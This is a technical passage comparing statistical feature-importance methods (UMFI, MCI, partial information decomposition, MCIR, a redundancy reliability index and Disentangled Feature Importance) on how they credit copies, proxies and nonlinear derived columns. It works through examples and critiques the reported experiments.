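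Even without any copies, the score is ambiguous, because several transformations can satisfy step 1. In a table with only Z and W, the obvious choice for scoring Z is S = W. But W multiplied by the sign of Z is also independent of Z, and anyone who knows Z can recover W from it. This version of S explains none of the variance of Z + W + noise by itself, so Z would score 2 instead of 1. The proof of the axiom avoids the ambiguity by using the same transformation before and after the table gains a column, but actual software may not do so.

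Incomplete removal is a more practical concern. Janssen and colleagues remove the dependence on feature j with either linear regression or optimal transport, which reshapes each column's distribution so that it no longer varies with feature j. Linear regression subtracts 3Z from C and leaves Z³ − 3Z. This column is uncorrelated with Z, but a flexible predictor can still use it to explain 67% of the variance of Z, so the score of Z drops from 1 to 0.33. C scores 0.27 by the same calculation, and W still scores 1. The linear version of UMFI therefore splits credit again when the copy is nonlinear.

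The duplicate experiment did not test this case. Janssen and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with the outcome x₁ + x₂, a third column equal to x₁ plus a tiny normal error, and an irrelevant fourth column. Over 100 repetitions, UMFI with linear regression gave x₁ and x₂ about the same importance. MCI and UMFI with optimal transport gave x₂ slightly more importance than x₁, and MCI also gave the irrelevant column some. Linear regression had an advantage in this simulation because it removes all dependence between jointly normal columns. The researchers found that neither removal method made the columns independent in a hydrology dataset whose columns shared more information.

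#### Features that are useful only for correcting others

MCI and UMFI differ most clearly on features that are unrelated to the outcome but improve another predictor. In one simulation, a hidden cause H drives the outcome, and the data include x₂ and x₃ = x₂ + H. Subtracting x₂ from x₃ reveals H. In the population, this lets x₂ add about 0.9 of the variance due to H, so it gets a high MCI. In the experiment, x₂ and its own cause x₁ together received more than half of the total MCI. UMFI gave them almost none, because removing x₂ from x₃ leaves H, and x₂ adds nothing to H.

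Here UMFI followed another of the paper's axioms, which requires a positive score exactly when a feature and the outcome are linked by a causal path or a common cause. A score that satisfies this axiom cannot separate signals from proxies, because a proxy for a cause of the outcome always has such a link. Janssen and colleagues defend the axiom by citing Grömping, who argued that one cannot tell from data whether a feature causes Z or Z causes the feature, so a score should credit the feature in both cases.

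They also tested the scores on 571 breast cancer patients, using ten genes known to be associated with the disease and 40 randomly chosen genes whose values they had shuffled. Both scores gave importance to all ten real genes. The median MCI was above zero for every shuffled gene, while UMFI with linear regression gave 39 of the 40 a median of zero. UMFI varied more between runs, but in one hour it could score about 4,000 features, compared with 19 for exact MCI, which needs a model for every subset of features. Shuffling a gene also breaks its dependence on the others, so the test shows that UMFI can reject noise but provides little evidence about how it treats proxies.

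### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The scores so far give each feature a single number. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, instead divides the information that two features A and B contain about an outcome into four parts:

- redundant information R, which either feature provides
- unique information U_A, which only A provides
- unique information U_B, which only B provides
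- synergistic information S, which only the two together provide

With I for mutual information in bits, the parts must satisfy

I(Y; A) = R + U_A,

I(Y; B) = R + U_B,

I(Y; A, B) = R + U_A + U_B + S.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of one part, usually the redundancy.

For many proxies, the equations determine the parts if none can be negative. When the noise in Y has variance 1, Z and its copy C each provide 0.29 bits, and together they still provide 0.29 bits, so all of the information must be redundant. For Z and the noisy proxy Q with ρ = 0.9, 0.23 bits are redundant, 0.07 bits are unique to Z, and Q has no unique information. As with conditional importance, this asymmetry between Z and Q separates the signal from the noisy proxy.

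The ambiguity appears with Z and W. Each provides 0.29 bits about Y, and together they provide 0.79 bits. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, so all 0.29 bits are redundant and neither feature has unique information, even though Z and W are independent. Another definition counts as redundant only what one could compute exactly from either feature alone. Under that definition, redundancy is zero, each feature has 0.29 bits of unique information, and synergy is 0.21 bits.

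The second definition seems better for Z and W, but it fails for Z and Q. No quantity can be computed exactly from Z alone and also from Q alone, so the redundancy is zero despite the correlation of 0.9. The equations then give a synergy of −0.23 bits, which has no clear meaning. Researchers have proposed many other definitions but have not agreed on one.

The number of parts also grows quickly, because the decomposition needs one for each way that sets of features can share information. Three features need 18 parts, four need 166 and five need 7,579. Even when the parts are clear, the decomposition doesn't credit any particular column with the redundant information.

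### MCIR

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, use only one piece of this picture, the information that a feature adds to a few closely related ones. The name stands for Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio. The calculation works as follows:

1. For feature j, choose a small neighbourhood of other features that depend on it, for example those with a correlation of at least 0.6.
2. Let U be the information that j provides about the model's output once the neighbourhood is known.
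3. Let J be the information that j and its neighbourhood provide together.
4. The score is 2U/(U + J), which lies between 0 and 1.

We can compute the score for the running example by using the outcome Y in place of a model's output. Z and C are in each other's neighbourhoods and add nothing to each other, so both score 0. W has no neighbours, so U equals J and W scores 1. If Q replaces C, Z scores 0.37, Q scores 0 and W scores 1. MCIR therefore separates a signal from a noisy proxy but gives zero to a signal with an exact copy, just as LOCO does. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and say that keeping one of two duplicates requires an outside rule, such as comparing the copy with the original but not the reverse.

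The ratio does not reflect how important a feature is. Any feature without neighbours scores 1 if it provides any information, so a column that explains 0.1% of the outcome's variance would tie with W. The score also depends on the screening. If the outcome were Z² + W + noise and the table contained both Z and Z², their correlation of zero would keep them out of each other's neighbourhoods, and both would score 1.

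#### What the experiments support

The main test of redundancy uses simulated household electricity data with four true features. The researchers added up to 40 noisy copies of the most important feature, the base load, and checked whether the four originals kept their order of importance. With 10 to 40 copies, MCIR reversed about 1.5 of the six pairs of original features on average, a related score that ignores neighbourhoods reversed three, and plain mutual information reversed about four.

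The comparison with mutual information cannot show that MCIR handles copies better, because the mutual information between a feature and a fixed model's output does not depend on the other columns in the table. If the mutual information ranking changed, something besides the added columns must have changed too, such as the model's output or the estimation error. MCIR should also rank the base load lower once copies are available, because the base load then has little unique information. The researchers also measured how far the originals' scores moved, and with 40 copies MCIR did no better than mutual information on this measure (0.610 against 0.608).

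A comparison with other scores on similar data is more informative:

| Score | True features in the top four | Share of importance on proxies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 3.3 | 1.3% | 0.07 s |
| LOCO | 3.1 | 0.9% | 1.8 s |
| Shapley importance | 1.5 | 66% | 14 s |

MCIR and LOCO were about equally good at giving the proxies little or no credit, but MCIR was faster. The proxies' share was high under Shapley importance partly because its definition gives them credit and partly because of estimation error.

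MCIR performed worse with derived nonlinear columns. In a test designed to expose its weaknesses, the table contained two independent normal features, X₁ and X₂, three derived columns (X₁X₂ plus noise, sin(X₁) and cos(X₂)), and 25 columns of pure noise. The output was a weighted sum of the three derived columns plus noise. With neighbourhoods based on correlation, MCIR ranked an average of 61% of the derived columns in its top five. Mutual information and permutation importance always ranked all three in their top five, along with X₁ and X₂.

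Sengupta and colleagues attribute this failure to the screening, since X₁X₂ has almost no correlation with X₁ or X₂. But when they supplied neighbourhoods that included the interaction, none of the five relevant columns ranked in the top five. The better neighbourhoods captured more of the redundancy, so the relevant columns received even less credit. MCIR is therefore unsuitable for finding every column that carries a signal.

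A test on real electricity demand in five Norwegian regions supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced features with their averages, starting with the ones each score ranked highest. In every region, the model's accuracy fell more slowly under MCIR's ranking than under those of SHAP, mutual information and a kernel measure of dependence. One would expect this from a score that ranks strong signals low when other columns also contain them.

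### A reliability index for redundancy

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how well an attribution method handles redundant features. The index compares two sets of attributions. The first comes from a table containing a near-copy of a feature, after deleting the copy's own attribution. The second comes from a table in which the copy has been merged into the original. The index is 1/(1 + D), where D is the average distance, or drift, between the two sets, so a perfect score is 1.

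The next table applies this idea to importance scores in the running example. The definition also rescales the surviving feature, but this does not affect the scores here.

| Score | With C: Z, C, W | Without C: Z, W | Drift | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley importance | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| LOCO | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| MCIR | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| MCI | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
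| 1 for every column | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show that an attribution method can have a high index without being informative. The paper makes the same point with a method that returns constant attributions, which got a perfect index but was useless for choosing predictive features. The index also penalizes Shapley importance for a harmless split. Deleting C's attribution loses 0.5, whereas adding it to Z's would give exactly the score Z has without C.

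The paper reports a drift of exactly zero for MCIR on all its datasets, but according to a note, these zeros hold by construction and are not measurements. They are therefore not evidence that MCIR is the most reliable method. They also conflict with the calculation above, in which the score of Z rises from 0 to 1 once its copy is removed. The later *MCIR* paper measured a similar drift in its household electricity experiment and found values between 0.45 and 0.61 after copies were added.

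Other values in the same results also need caution. On smartphone data, the redundancy drift was 0.76 for SHAP and between 0.996 and 0.998 for permutation importance and two gradient-based methods, so the index hardly distinguishes the other three. One SHAP distance between successive versions of a model is −0.29, although a distance cannot be negative. The index is a reasonable check on whether adding a copy of a feature changes an explanation, but it measures only consistency, not whether the credit went to the signal or to a proxy.

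### Disentangled Feature Importance

Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI), by Du and colleagues, tries to remove the effect of dependence, like Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated score, but replaces all the features with independent ones:

1. Map the original features to new features L₁, L₂, … that are independent of each other.
2. Compute the LOCO score of each new feature. Because they are independent, none can stand in for another.
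3. Return the importance to the original features. Each original feature receives the score of every Lⱼ, multiplied by the square of how fast the original changes as Lⱼ changes, averaged over the data.

The simplest case has two normal features, Z and Q, with a correlation of 0.9, and an outcome equal to Z plus noise. The symmetric way to build them from independent features is

Z = 0.847L₁ + 0.531L₂,

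Q = 0.531L₁ + 0.847L₂.

The squares of these coefficients are 0.718 and 0.282. Since the outcome follows Z, these are also the LOCO scores of L₁ and L₂. Step 3 then gives

Z: 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595,

Q: 0.718 × 0.282 + 0.282 × 0.718 = 0.405.

These are exactly the Shapley values of Z and Q. The two methods agree whenever the outcome is linear in two normal features, so DFI also gives the proxy a large share of the credit. Du and colleagues intend this because they want to show which measurements carry a signal. They warn that a high score is not a reason to keep a feature in a minimal set.

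#### How the map changes the scores

Unlike Shapley importance, DFI depends on a choice of map in step 1. Du and colleagues describe it as a family of scores, with one member for each choice. By default, they use optimal transport, which moves the data to independent normal features at the lowest total squared distance, with an adjustable amount of smoothing. Their theory also covers maps that handle the features one at a time, each taking whatever the earlier ones leave unexplained. For the example above, the scores are:

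| Map | Z | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| One at a time, Z first | 1 | 0.81 |
| One at a time, Q first | 0.69 | 0.81 |

With Q first, the proxy ranks above the only feature that affects the outcome. The scores also add up to more than the explainable variance under both maps that take one feature at a time.

The credit for exact copies also depends on the map. As ρ approaches 1, the symmetric map gives each of the two columns half the credit. In their example of two identical columns, Du and colleagues instead set L₁ equal to the shared signal and make L₂ pure noise. Both columns then follow L₁ exactly, and each gets full credit, as with MCI.

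#### Nonlinear copies

The same choice of L₁ can give a nonlinear column a higher score than the feature it is computed from. Du and colleagues derive the scores for a feature and its standardized square. If the feature is normally distributed, their formula gives the square twice the feature's score, even when the outcome depends only on the feature. In the running example with Z² as the added column, Z and W would score 1 and Z² would score 2, although Z² does not help predict Y.

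The cause is the squared rate of change in step 3. Z changes at a constant rate of 1 as L₁ changes. The standardized square, (Z² − 1)/√2, changes at a rate of √2·Z, whose average square is 2. The standardized cube, Z³/√15, changes at a rate of 3Z²/√15, whose average square is 27/15, or 1.8. The scores for Z, C and W are therefore 1, 1.8 and 1.

With this map, any smooth nonlinear function of Z with variance 1 scores higher than Z itself, not just squares and cubes. This follows from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, under which the variance of a smooth function of a normal variable is at most the average square of its derivative, with equality only for straight lines. DFI would then consistently rank derived columns above the feature they came from. The default transport map spreads Z and Z³ over two independent features instead of one, so its scores could be quite different and would also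 vary with the amount of smoothing.
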